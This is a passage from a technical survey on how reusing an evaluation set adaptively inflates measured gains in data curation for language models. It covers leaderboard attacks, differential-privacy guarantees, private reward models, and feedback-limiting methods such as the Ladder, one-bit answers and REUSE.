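The approximation uses the slope of $\Phi$ at zero, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and is accurate when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. For 5,000 items, the false gains in percentage points are as follows.

| Number of guessers | Fixed-list limit, 95% | Average gain of the best guesser | Average gain of the vote |
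|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 28.8 |

With ten queries the vote is hardly better than the best guesser, but with 50 it exceeds the fixed-list limit. A team needs about 5,500 items to keep the error of 500 fixed policies within 3 points, but about 56,000 to keep the vote's average gain down to 3 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) describe the general pattern in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The number of items required grows with the logarithm of the number of queries for a fixed list, but in proportion to the number of queries when they are chosen adaptively and the answers are exact averages. Adding noise to the answers can reduce the number of items that adaptive queries require.

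Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe the vote as a way to climb the public ranking in a machine-learning competition. Their competitor discards the low-scoring guessers instead of reversing them, which leaves about half the voters and would reduce the gain in the example from 10 points to about 7. They simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The vote's public score improved as submissions accumulated, but its guesses for the other 8,000 labels were still random. Blum and Hardt also prove that the false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ even if every published score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.4 points for 5,000 items. Rounding scores to one decimal place would therefore not stop it.

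Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried a similar attack on the public records of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of routers, each of which sent every prompt to one of two real models according to a random rule, and then combined the promising ones into a final router by majority vote. In one version, the benchmark published a router's total score only if it was a new record. In the other, it published a router's separate task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task.

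The gap in this table is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out items at any point in a trial. Each figure is the 90th percentile across 250 trials, in percentage points. A false win means the final router ranked first against the original models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Gap, total score | Gap, task scores | False wins, total score | False wins, task scores |
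|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. The attack used 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than the number of models a curation team could train. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is still relevant to curation, because task scores gave larger gaps on all four benchmarks. In the data-selection experiments by Kang and colleagues, the agent received the total and the separate scores on eight benchmarks after each training run, so counting each run as one query would understate how much the agent learned about the evaluation set.

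### From guessers to data mixtures

Ordinary tuning can produce the same kind of false gain without a vote. In an invented example, a model starts by guessing on all 5,000 yes/no items and scores 50%. A team then tries 500 small changes to its data mixture. Each change reverses the model's answers on a separate group of ten items, and none improves the model on fresh items. The team keeps a change only if the score rises.

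In a group of ten guesses, the better of the original answers and their opposites gets 6.23 right on average. After 500 trials, the score is therefore about 62%, slightly higher than the vote's, but the score on fresh items is still 50%. The team has kept about 190 changes, which added an average of 0.07 percentage points each. Each increase on the evaluation set was real, so checking the records would reveal no mistake.

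Dwork and colleagues give a similar example in their 2014 paper. An analyst has $n$ records with $d$ attributes, all pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation one. The analyst computes each attribute's average on the records, flips the sign of the attributes whose average is negative, adds all the attributes together, and scales the sum to have a standard deviation of one. This combination has a true mean of zero, but its expected average on the $n$ records is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{d/n}$. With 500 attributes and 5,000 records, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

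Real searches also keep very small improvements. In the ten-round session from Kang and colleagues, the last two changes the agent kept added 0.07 and 0.04 points, far less than the spread among random selections. But ten queries are too few for lucky choices to add up to the gain in the invented example.

Real mixtures are less flexible than guessers, partly because a mixture usually has few adjustable parts. Most of that agent's policies changed only the shares of five image sources, and only four of those shares can vary freely because all five must add up to 100%. Suppose a team commits beforehand to a grid with 20 settings for each of four shares, and to one training run for each mixture. The grid contains 160,000 mixtures, and the fixed-list formula with 5,000 items gives a limit of 4.0 points for all of them at once. The limit holds however the team chooses mixtures from the grid,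 because every model it could train was on the list from the start.

Many items also can't add to the gain under any choice of mixture, such as those that every plausible model answers correctly. If only a fraction $u$ of the items are uncertain, the vote gains about $\sqrt{k/(un)}/\pi$ on those $un$ items. Averaged over the whole test, this is $\sqrt u$ times the original gain. If a quarter of the items are uncertain, 500 queries yield about 5 points instead of 10.

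Models trained on similar mixtures tend to get the same items right and wrong, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores. Two independent guessers differ on half the items, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point on 5,000 items. If two trained models are equally good and differ in correctness on only 4% of the items, the standard deviation is 0.28 points. Changes to a mixture also interact during training, so a team that combines two changes can't count on keeping the items each one gained, the way it could with the separate groups of ten.

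Overfitting to a test can take more queries when each item has more plausible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the $\sqrt{k/n}$ growth is the worst case for yes/no tests. With $m$ equally plausible answers to each item, the same false gain takes at least about $m$ times as many queries, as long as the number of queries is small compared with $n/m$. For a real test, they suggest reading $n$ as the number of items still hard to classify and $m$ as the number of plausible answers to each.

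They also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries, whereas the yes/no vote gains 10 points at the same ratio of queries to items. The huge number of possible answers a chat model can give to each prompt offers less protection than it might seem to, because a judge that only accepts or rejects answers still produces a yes/no score.

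Kang and colleagues found that agents sometimes just changed the random seed, the closest equivalent in curation to adding another guesser. Other curation methods are much more flexible than a choice of shares. In another of their experiments, the agent looked at evaluation items that the model had failed, named a weakness, and had a second model rewrite training examples to address it. An automatic check rejected training text that closely overlapped with the test questions. The check could still miss an example that taught the answer in other words, so an agent with enough rounds could fit individual items in a way that adjusting five shares could not. With the best rewriting model, the score on the benchmarks that had guided the rewriting rose from 34.1 after ten rounds to 34.7 after twenty.

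## How differential privacy limits what repeated queries leak

A vote over 500 guessers can score 60% on a reused test because each exact score reveals a little about the particular items in the evaluation set. If the scores revealed less, a team could run more queries on the same items. Differential privacy sets a precise limit on how much the scores reveal. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a database, but the mathematics works for any records, including evaluation items.

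### A limit on the influence of one item

Two evaluation sets are neighbours if they differ in one item. A randomized procedure $M$ that releases something about an evaluation set is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $S$ and $S'$ and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(S)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S')\in O)+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that replacing one item can barely change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a team adopts a new filter whenever a noisy score exceeds 66%, which happens half the time on one evaluation set. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, replacing one item in that set can raise the probability of adoption to 55.3% at most. An exact score gives no such protection. If the model gets 3,300 of 5,000 items right, replacing one of the items it gets right with one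 it gets wrong always lowers the count to 3,299. A useful private score therefore has to contain some randomness.

Anything computed from a private release, without going back to the data, is as private as the release itself. This property is called post-processing. If an agent reads a noisy score, changes its filter and trains a new model, that model is a private function of the evaluation set, however the agent chose the filter. Dwork and colleagues (2014) use this property to cover every possible analyst, by treating the scoring system and the analyst as one private algorithm whose output is the next query. The protection ends if the agent reads the evaluation items themselves. Kang and colleagues, for example, let an agent study the items that a model had failed.

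Privacy losses from separate releases add up, which is called composition. A hundred scores with $\varepsilon=0.01$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. Dwork and colleagues also give a tighter rule in their 2015 paper. For $k$ adaptive releases that are each $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private, the whole sequence is $(\varepsilon',k\delta+\delta')$-private with

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

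For $\delta'$ of one in a million, the hundred scores have a combined $\varepsilon'$ of 0.54, and 400 scores have 1.09 instead of 4, so four times as many queries only double the privacy loss. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that composition and post-processing let an analyst build a long private procedure out of small private parts. Older measures of an algorithm's stability lacked both properties, so they could not cover a team that keeps reacting to its results.

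### From private answers to population averages

By the transfer theorem, differential privacy limits overfitting. If a differentially private system's answers are close to the exact averages on the evaluation set, they are also close to the population averages, even when the queries are adaptive. Dwork and colleagues proved the first version in 2014. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave the best possible form. If the answers are within $\alpha$ of the evaluation-set averages and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\alpha$, then with high probability the answers are within a constant multiple of $\alpha$ of the population averages.

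*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that makes the reason easier to see.

1. Imagine that, after the last answer, someone replaces the evaluation set with another one. They draw it at random from all the sets that could have led to the same answers, in proportion to how probable each set now is. This does not change the joint distribution of sets and answers, so the answers must usually be close to the new set's averages as well.
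2. The answers were already fixed when the new set was drawn. They can be close to the averages of most such sets only if they are close to the mean over all of them, which is the posterior mean.
3. Privacy keeps the posterior mean close to the population mean. By Bayes' rule, if $\delta=0$, seeing the answers can raise the probability that the set contains a particular item in a particular place by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a query whose values lie between 0 and 1, the two means can then differ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$.

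Adding the two gaps gives the theorem. If the answers are within $\alpha$ of the evaluation-set averages except with probability $\beta$, then for any positive $c$ and $d$ they are within

$$\alpha+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+c+2d$$

of the population averages, except with probability $\beta/c+\delta/d$.

Neither condition is enough alone. Exact scores match the evaluation set perfectly, but they reveal enough about its items for the vote to overfit. A system that answers 50% to every query is perfectly private, but its answers are useless because they don't depend on the evaluation set.

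The population average in the theorem is the evaluator's long-run score, not true quality. In the earlier invented example of a lenient judge, an ideal private system would remove the 2 points of sampling luck from the reported gain but leave the 3 points of systematic error.

### Adding Gaussian noise

The simplest private system is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each exact average. Changing one of $n$ items moves an average by at most $1/n$. With 5,000 items and a $\sigma$ of 1 percentage point, the average moves by at most 0.02 points, which shifts the distribution of answers by at most a fiftieth of its standard deviation. Over $k$ queries the shifts combine to at most $\sqrt k/(n\sigma)$ standard deviations, and $\varepsilon$ is of that order, up to a logarithmic factor.

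By the transfer theorem, the total error is then roughly

$$\sigma+\frac{\sqrt k}{n\sigma}.$$

Adding noise makes each answer less accurate but makes it harder for the team to fit its policies to the items. The sum of the errors from these two effects is smallest when they are equal, at $\sigma=k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, where the total error is of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. If the team tolerates an error of $\alpha$, it can therefore make on the order of $n^2\alpha^4$ queries.

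Ignoring constants, this allows about 150 queries for 5,000 items and an error of 5 points, and 400 queries for 50,000 items and an error of 2 points. Answering with exact averages, or using separate items for every query, allows only about $n\alpha^2$ queries, or 12 and 20 in these two cases, so adding noise squares the number of queries. The first result from Dwork and colleagues was of order $n^2\alpha^5$, or about 8 queries in the first case, so the sharper theorem from Bassily and colleagues makes a large difference at realistic sizes.

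For 500 queries on 5,000 items, the balance above sets the noise at $\sigma = 6.7$ points. A guesser's score typically differs from 50% by only 0.7 points, so the noise mostly hides which guessers did well, and the vote's average false gain falls from 10 points to about 1.

But noise of 6.7 points would also hide real gains from curation, which are often only a point or two. To keep the error within half a point over 100 queries, a team would need about 400,000 items, even ignoring constant factors.

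### When the guarantee beats splitting the data

The constants in these guarantees can greatly increase the number of evaluation items needed. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) writes out the constants in the theorem of Bassily and colleagues. To guarantee an error of at most $\alpha$, the system must have an $\varepsilon$ of $\alpha/64$ and give answers within $\alpha/8$ of the evaluation-set averages. For one query with an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the Gaussian mechanism would need about 1.5 million items to meet both conditions, while an exact score on 738 new items gives the same guarantee.

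Jung and colleagues greatly reduced the constants and wrote the Gaussian mechanism's error as an explicit formula. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an error of up to 11 points for a single query on 5,000 items, compared with 1.9 points for an exact score. For 150 queries on the same items, the limit is about 45 points, although the estimate without constants was 5. Splitting the items so that each query gets its own 33 would lower the limit to 36 points. With 50,000 items and 400 queries, adding noise gives a slightly lower limit than splitting, 18 points compared with 20. None of these guarantees would help a team choose between two data mixtures.

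*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that the proven bounds beat splitting the data among the queries only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. In one comparison, the target was an error of at most 5 points at 95% confidence, and the paper's Gaussian bound could not guarantee that accuracy for even one query at any dataset size considered.

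They also tested how much a better proof could improve the mechanism's guarantee. With 5,000 items, they let an analyst use $k$ noisy answers to build the most damaging final query. Even for 50,000 queries, the proven limit on the typical error was within a factor of 2.5 of the error they observed. A better proof can therefore add little against an analyst who is trying to overfit. A much better guarantee would have to rely on the fact that ordinary teams search in a less damaging way.

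One such advantage is that teams often train models in batches. In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm for $k$ queries in $r$ rounds, where queries depend only on results from earlier rounds. It needs on the order of $r\ln k/\alpha^2$ items, and it works even when the start of each round is unknown. A team that knows when each round starts can use separate items for each one. With 5,000 items and 200 policies in five rounds of 40, each round gets 1,000 items, and the fixed-list formula limits the error of all 200 scores to 6.7 points. If every policy depended on all the earlier scores, each policy would get only 25 items, and the limit would be 42 points.

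### Thresholdout

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise to every answer, even when the query involves no overfitting. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, uses the protected data sparingly. It requires an open set, which the team may examine freely, and a protected set from the same distribution. In the original paper these are a training set and a holdout set, but in a curation project both could consist of evaluation items. A query might be the share of items that a trained model passes.

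The algorithm has a threshold $T$, a budget $B$ and a noise scale $b$. It draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails.

1. Add noise of scale $2b$ to $T$ to get a working threshold $\hat T$.
2. When a query arrives, stop if the budget is used up.
3. Compute the query's average on the open set and on the hidden set, and draw a value $\eta$ from noise of scale $4b$.
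4. If the two averages differ by at most $\hat T+\eta$, release the open-set average.
5. If they differ by more, release the hidden-set average plus noise of scale $b$, subtract one from $B$, and draw a new $\hat T$ as in step 1.

In step 4 the team learns only that the two averages roughly agree, because it could have computed the open-set average itself. The noise in the threshold stops the team from working out the hidden-set average by sending queries that fall close to the threshold. Only step 5 uses up the budget, so the number of items needed grows logarithmically with the total number of queries but with about the square root of $B$, the number of times the team may overfit the open set.

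The constants are again a problem, because the conditions in the proof require about 5.5 million hidden items for 100 queries, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 1. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones for their experiment.

That experiment used 10,000 open records and 10,000 hidden ones. Each record had 10,000 attributes, all random noise, and a random label of 1 or −1, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label strongly enough, and with the same sign, in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the open set into a simple classifier. When the analyst used the hidden set in the ordinary way, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but it was right only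 50% of the time on new data.

The researchers then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points and a noise setting of 1 point. The analyst no longer overfitted the hidden set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, enough for an ideal classifier to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

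These results show that Thresholdout can work well beyond what its proof guarantees, but they come from 100 runs on artificial data with one kind of analyst. The threshold also limits its use for curation, because Thresholdout will usually release an open-set score unchanged if it is too high by less than about 4 points. A team that tunes its data mixture on the open set could gain 3 false points there without a warning.

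*Guess and Check*, a method proposed by Rogers and colleagues, is similar but attaches an error margin to every answer. It computes a guess and a margin from one part of the data and checks them against a hidden part. It releases the guess if it passes. Otherwise, it releases a rounded average from the hidden part and uses wider margins for later queries. The margins are valid for any analyst because the method counts the possible sequences of passes and failures, which are few when failures are rare.

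In simulations, Guess and Check answered about a hundred times as many queries as the best Gaussian bound allowed, and with about 2,000 items or more it beat simple baselines such as splitting the data. In one run with 30,000 items, it answered 40,000 queries with four failures, and its margins were nearly always within twice the real error. But the margins started at 6 points and reached their ceiling of 17 after four failures. The simulation was also a fairly easy test, because the analyst sent an adaptive query only when the query's number was a perfect square, about 200 times in 40,000, whereas in a curation search almost every query may be adaptive.

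### What no algorithm can guarantee

No efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed a limit of about $n^3$, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to order $n^2$. Private algorithms can already answer nearly that many queries at a fixed accuracy, so requiring privacy barely reduces the number an efficient algorithm can answer in the worst case.

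Both proofs construct an analyst who recovers the hidden items from the answers. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, which was designed for tracing pirated films. Each customer gets a copy with different marks, so the marks in a pirated copy identify someone who supplied it. In the proofs, the evaluation items correspond to the customers, the queries to the marks, and the system's answers to the pirated copy. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round of about $n^2$ queries identifies one item, which the next round leaves out. After about $n$ rounds, the analyst knows almost the whole evaluation set and can write a query for which that set is badly unrepresentative. Steinke and Ullman use a code that adapts to the answers and finds nearly all the items with about $n^2$ queries in total.

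Unlike a curation team, this analyst knows the true distribution of the items. A team that knew this would not need an evaluation set. The analyst also encrypts its queries so that the system cannot tell what they would return for items outside the set. The proofs assume that secure encryption is possible and that the items have many independent features, so that the number of possible items grows faster than any power of $n$. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version without encryption, which holds even against a system with unlimited computing power but needs items with about $n^2$ features. The results rule out a better guarantee that covers every possible analyst, but they are not evidence that ordinary searches overfit this badly.

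At the scale of a curation project, the accuracy of the answers matters more than the $n^2$ limit, which is 25 million queries for 5,000 items. Bassily and colleagues report that, for high-dimensional items and a given error $\alpha$, known algorithms can answer about $n^2\alpha^4$ queries, and lower bounds rule out more than about $n^2\alpha^2$. For 5,000 items and an error of 5 percentage points, these are about 150 and 62,500 queries, and the theory does not settle what is possible between them.

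Reporting only the best result so far can require fewer items than answering every query, but less reliably when there are several measures of success. Allouah and Duchi consider a benchmark whose users choose how to weight its criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\ln k$, tracking the best score under every weighting needs about $\sqrt k$ items at a fixed accuracy, as many as answering $k$ adaptive queries in full. A curation team that compares models on many tasks without fixing the weights in advance may be closer to this case than to a contest with one score.

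Slower algorithms can answer far more queries. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives one that needs a number of items $n$ that grows only as a power of $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of queries, so it can answer a number of queries nearly exponential in $n$. Such algorithms coordinate their answers instead of adding separate noise to each. One kind answers from a model of the whole population and uses the data only to correct the model when it is wrong. The model must assign a probability to every possible item, and there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody could run this kind of algorithm on raw text.

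### Training the reward model privately

A team can also apply differential privacy to the preference data behind its reward model, protecting each comparison between two answers. If the training procedure is differentially private, the guarantee covers the reward model's weights. Every score the model later gives is post-processing of those weights, so no amount of scoring or filtering weakens the guarantee.

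*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) makes only the reward model private and uses it to re-rank answers from an existing model. Training the language model privately as well would add noise to it directly and could leave it worse than before. The reward model's privacy guarantee covers later stages only if they do not use the private data again. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), a system for medical conversations, the fine-tuning, the reward model and the reinforcement learning all use the same dialogues, so the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the values for the three stages. For the same reason, a team that trains 30 private reward models on one set of comparisons and keeps the best has to count the privacy loss from all 30.

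Differential privacy limits how far the reward model can depend on any single label. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, one lucky comparison put a worthless option first. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, reversing that label could change the probability of such a ranking by a factor of at most 1.105.

Differential privacy does not correct an error that many labels share. If most annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, removing any one annotator changes almost nothing, so a private reward model can learn the same preference. A curation policy that selects for length would then do so just as strongly with the private reward model. The formal guarantee also weakens as the number of changed labels grows, because changing $m$ labels can change a probability by a factor of $e^{m\varepsilon}$. For 5,000 labels and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that factor is $e^{50}$, which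 is too large to be a useful limit.

Privacy also adds some evaluator error. Cho and Sun prove that it adds a term to the loss in quality, separate from the ordinary error due to limited data. If privacy noise doubled the variance of the error in the earlier equal-variance example, keeping the top 10% of documents would raise mean quality by 1.01 standard deviations instead of 1.24.

The amount of noise needed depends on what the team wants to protect. If only the annotator's choice is private, the standard method is randomized response, which flips each label with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ before training. That is 38% of labels at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 48% at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where 50% would leave no information. If the prompt and the answers are private too, researchers usually use DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on the gradient and adds noise to every update. Simple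 methods that randomize the labels protect less than DP-SGD, but they worked better in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), which aligned models to answers from the World Values Survey.

The measured loss in performance from adding privacy varies widely. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) trained a reward model on about 39,000 comparisons with privatized labels and used it to improve a 1-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model scored 0.530 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.554 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, compared with 0.704 for a model trained by ordinary DPO without privacy. Some of that gap may come from the difference in training method. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO across several model families, but DPO trains the chat model directly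 and so produces no separate reward model that could score documents. Cho and Sun tested a private reward model on public comparisons of assistant answers and, with a 2-billion-parameter model, got better results than earlier private methods at every privacy level.

Another approach is to release private data instead of a private model. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) generates artificial comparisons from the real ones under a privacy guarantee. Post-processing does not weaken that guarantee, so a team can train as many reward models on the artificial data as it likes. The team would no longer have to count 30 training runs toward the privacy loss, provided it also compares the models without going back to the real data.

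If the privacy guarantee covers whole comparisons, a private reward model's accuracy on its own training comparisons should exceed its accuracy on new ones by no more than about $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ on average. This limit is 1 percentage point at $\varepsilon=0.01$, 10.5 points at 0.1 and 65 points at 0.5. A value of $\varepsilon$ that protects annotators reasonably well can therefore put almost no limit on overfitting. A curation team would get a much tighter estimate by testing the reward model on a few thousand new comparisons.

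## Releasing less feedback

Noise protects an evaluation set, but it also hides the small gains a curation team is looking for. A team can instead withhold most of the scores. The exact score of a policy that fails to beat the best one so far is of little use to the search, but it still leaks information about the particular items in the evaluation set. Several methods therefore report only improvements.

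### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. It has one setting, the step size $\eta$, and handles each new model in three steps.

1. Compute the model's exact score on the evaluation set.
2. If that score beats the last published score by more than $\eta$, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, publish the last published score again.

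Suppose the step is 2 points and the published score is 66%. If a model scores 67.5% or 40%, the returned score is 66%. If it scores 68.3%, the returned score is 68%.

Let $S_i$ be the score that model $i$ would get on unlimited items, and $R_t$ the score published after $t$ models. Blum and Hardt measure the accuracy of a ranking by its leaderboard error,

$$\max_{t\le k}\Big|\max_{i\le t}S_i-R_t\Big|,$$

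which is small if the published score always stays close to the true score of the best model so far. This is a weaker demand than an accurate answer to every query. The hardness results that stop efficient algorithms at about $n^2$ adaptive queries do not apply to it.

The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each new record is about $\eta$ higher or more, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ records. A list of when each record occurred and what its value was describes everything the analyst saw. For $k$ models there are at most $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$ such lists, and each list leads to one next model. The argument for a list fixed in advance then works with this number in place of $k$, and with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most

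$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{(1/\eta+2)\ln(4k/\eta)+1+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A large step hides real improvements, while a small one allows more records and so leaks more information. The best compromise gives an error of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

For 5,000 items, 50 queries and 95% confidence, the Ladder's best step is about 6 points and its limit is about 18 points. That is only slightly better than the 21-point limit for exact scores, and too loose for comparing data mixtures. The Ladder's advantage is larger in longer searches. With 5,000 queries, its limit rises only to about 21 points, while the limit for exact scores passes 100 points and is therefore uninformative.

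The Ladder withstands the vote of random guessers much better than its guarantee requires. If 500 guessers submit in turn, the $i$-th has about a $1/i$ chance of being the best so far. About seven therefore set a record, and the vote can combine only those seven. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack against the Ladder, using only the guessers that had raised the published score, the final score was off by no more than the luck of the best single guesser would explain.

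That experiment used a version of the Ladder without a fixed step, which publishes a new score if the gain exceeds $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new model and the best so far. For two models that differ on 4% of 5,000 items, the required gain is only about 0.28 points. The proof for the fixed-step Ladder does not cover this version. In a single comparison fixed in advance, a worthless change would pass about 15% of the time, and the rule does not correct for repeated or adaptive comparisons.

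Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a competition on the platform Kaggle through this version. The ranking barely changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. But the competitors had seen full scores when they made those submissions, so the replay can't show whether they would have found equally good models with less feedback.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the Ladder rule and reduces the error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to order $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as many items instead of eight times as many. Even for models fixed in advance, no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, at which halving the error would take four times as many items. The paper also proves that any further reduction in the Ladder's error would improve the best known methods for answering arbitrary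 adaptive queries.

The guarantee assumes a single running record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a competitor has $M$ accounts, each with its own record, the Ladder needs about $M/\varepsilon^3$ items to keep the error within $\varepsilon$. Ten curation agents would count as ten accounts if they had separate records, but as one account if they all had to beat the same record.

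### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues also withhold the score of each new best model. After each training run, the agent learns only whether the model beat the best so far. An improvement can be of any size, but the team limits the search in advance to at most $T$ queries and at most $K$ improvements. The search stops when it reaches either limit.

If the training data and all the random seeds are fixed, each sequence of yes-or-no answers determines which model the agent trains next. The set of possible models is therefore settled before anyone looks at the evaluation set, so counting them is enough, as it is with exact scores.

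The first answer is always yes, because there is nothing yet to beat. To identify the model at the $j$-th improvement, it is enough to know which of the other $T-1$ queries produced the other $j-1$ improvements. The number of possibilities is

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of these models. Bertran and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $K$ improvements and add up the chances of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score at every improvement is then within

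$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_jK/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its long-run value. For 5,000 items, 50 queries, seven improvements and $\delta=0.05$, the limits are as follows.

| Improvement | Possible sequences of answers | Limit on the error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

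Although the 50 queries are fully adaptive, the last limit is less than twice the 2.8 points for a list of 50 policies fixed in advance. Most of the benefit comes from the one-bit answers rather than the cap on improvements. Without the cap there are $2^{49}$ sequences, but the limit is still only 6.1 points.

These limits apply to single scores, and the errors in two scores can add up when one is compared with the other. If the first query is the baseline and the seventh improvement is the final model, the measured gain could be off by 2.4 + 4.7 = 7.1 points. A tighter version of the inequality narrows the margin most when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For an image classifier that was right on 94% of 5,000 items, it cut the margin from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. At a score of 66%, it would narrow the margin by only about 5%.

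The budgets must also be fixed before the first query. The proof doesn't apply if a team runs the search, counts four improvements and then reports the limit for a budget of four. Because any gain counts, chance improvements use up part of the budget. Fifty equally good models whose scores differ only by independent random error would produce about 4.5 improvements on average, including the first. The method limits the error in the final score, but it doesn't show that any particular change helped.

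Agents that received one-bit feedback did at least as well on eight machine-learning tasks as agents that saw full scores, so limiting feedback to one bit seems to do little harm to the search.

### Testing every change

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE that tests each change. The paper is about AI systems that modify themselves, but a data-curation loop has the same structure, with the current model as the system and a change of policy as the modification. For items that a model either passes or fails, each round works as follows.

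1. An agent proposes up to $K$ candidates. It may use its own development data and the earlier decisions, but no scores from the evaluation set.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same $n$ evaluation items. It counts the items that only the candidate passes, $n_+$, and those that only the current system passes, $n_-$. Items on which they agree drop out.
3. If the candidate were no better, each of the $M=n_++n_-$ remaining items would favour it with a probability of at most one half. The evidence against this is the sign-test p-value, the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin tosses.
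4. REUSE promotes a candidate if its p-value is below half of an error budget $\delta_{t,p}$, which depends on the round $t$ and the number of earlier promotions $p$. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The agent learns only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any.

The budget is where REUSE accounts for adaptivity. Before round $t$, the $p$ promotions could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ combinations of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. Each of these histories would have led to its own current system and its own $K$ new candidates. REUSE divides the total error probability $\alpha$ among all of these comparisons:

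$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ keep the total within $\alpha$ however long the search runs, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the search is a real improvement.

The smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2dL}{n}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2}{\delta_{t,p}},$$

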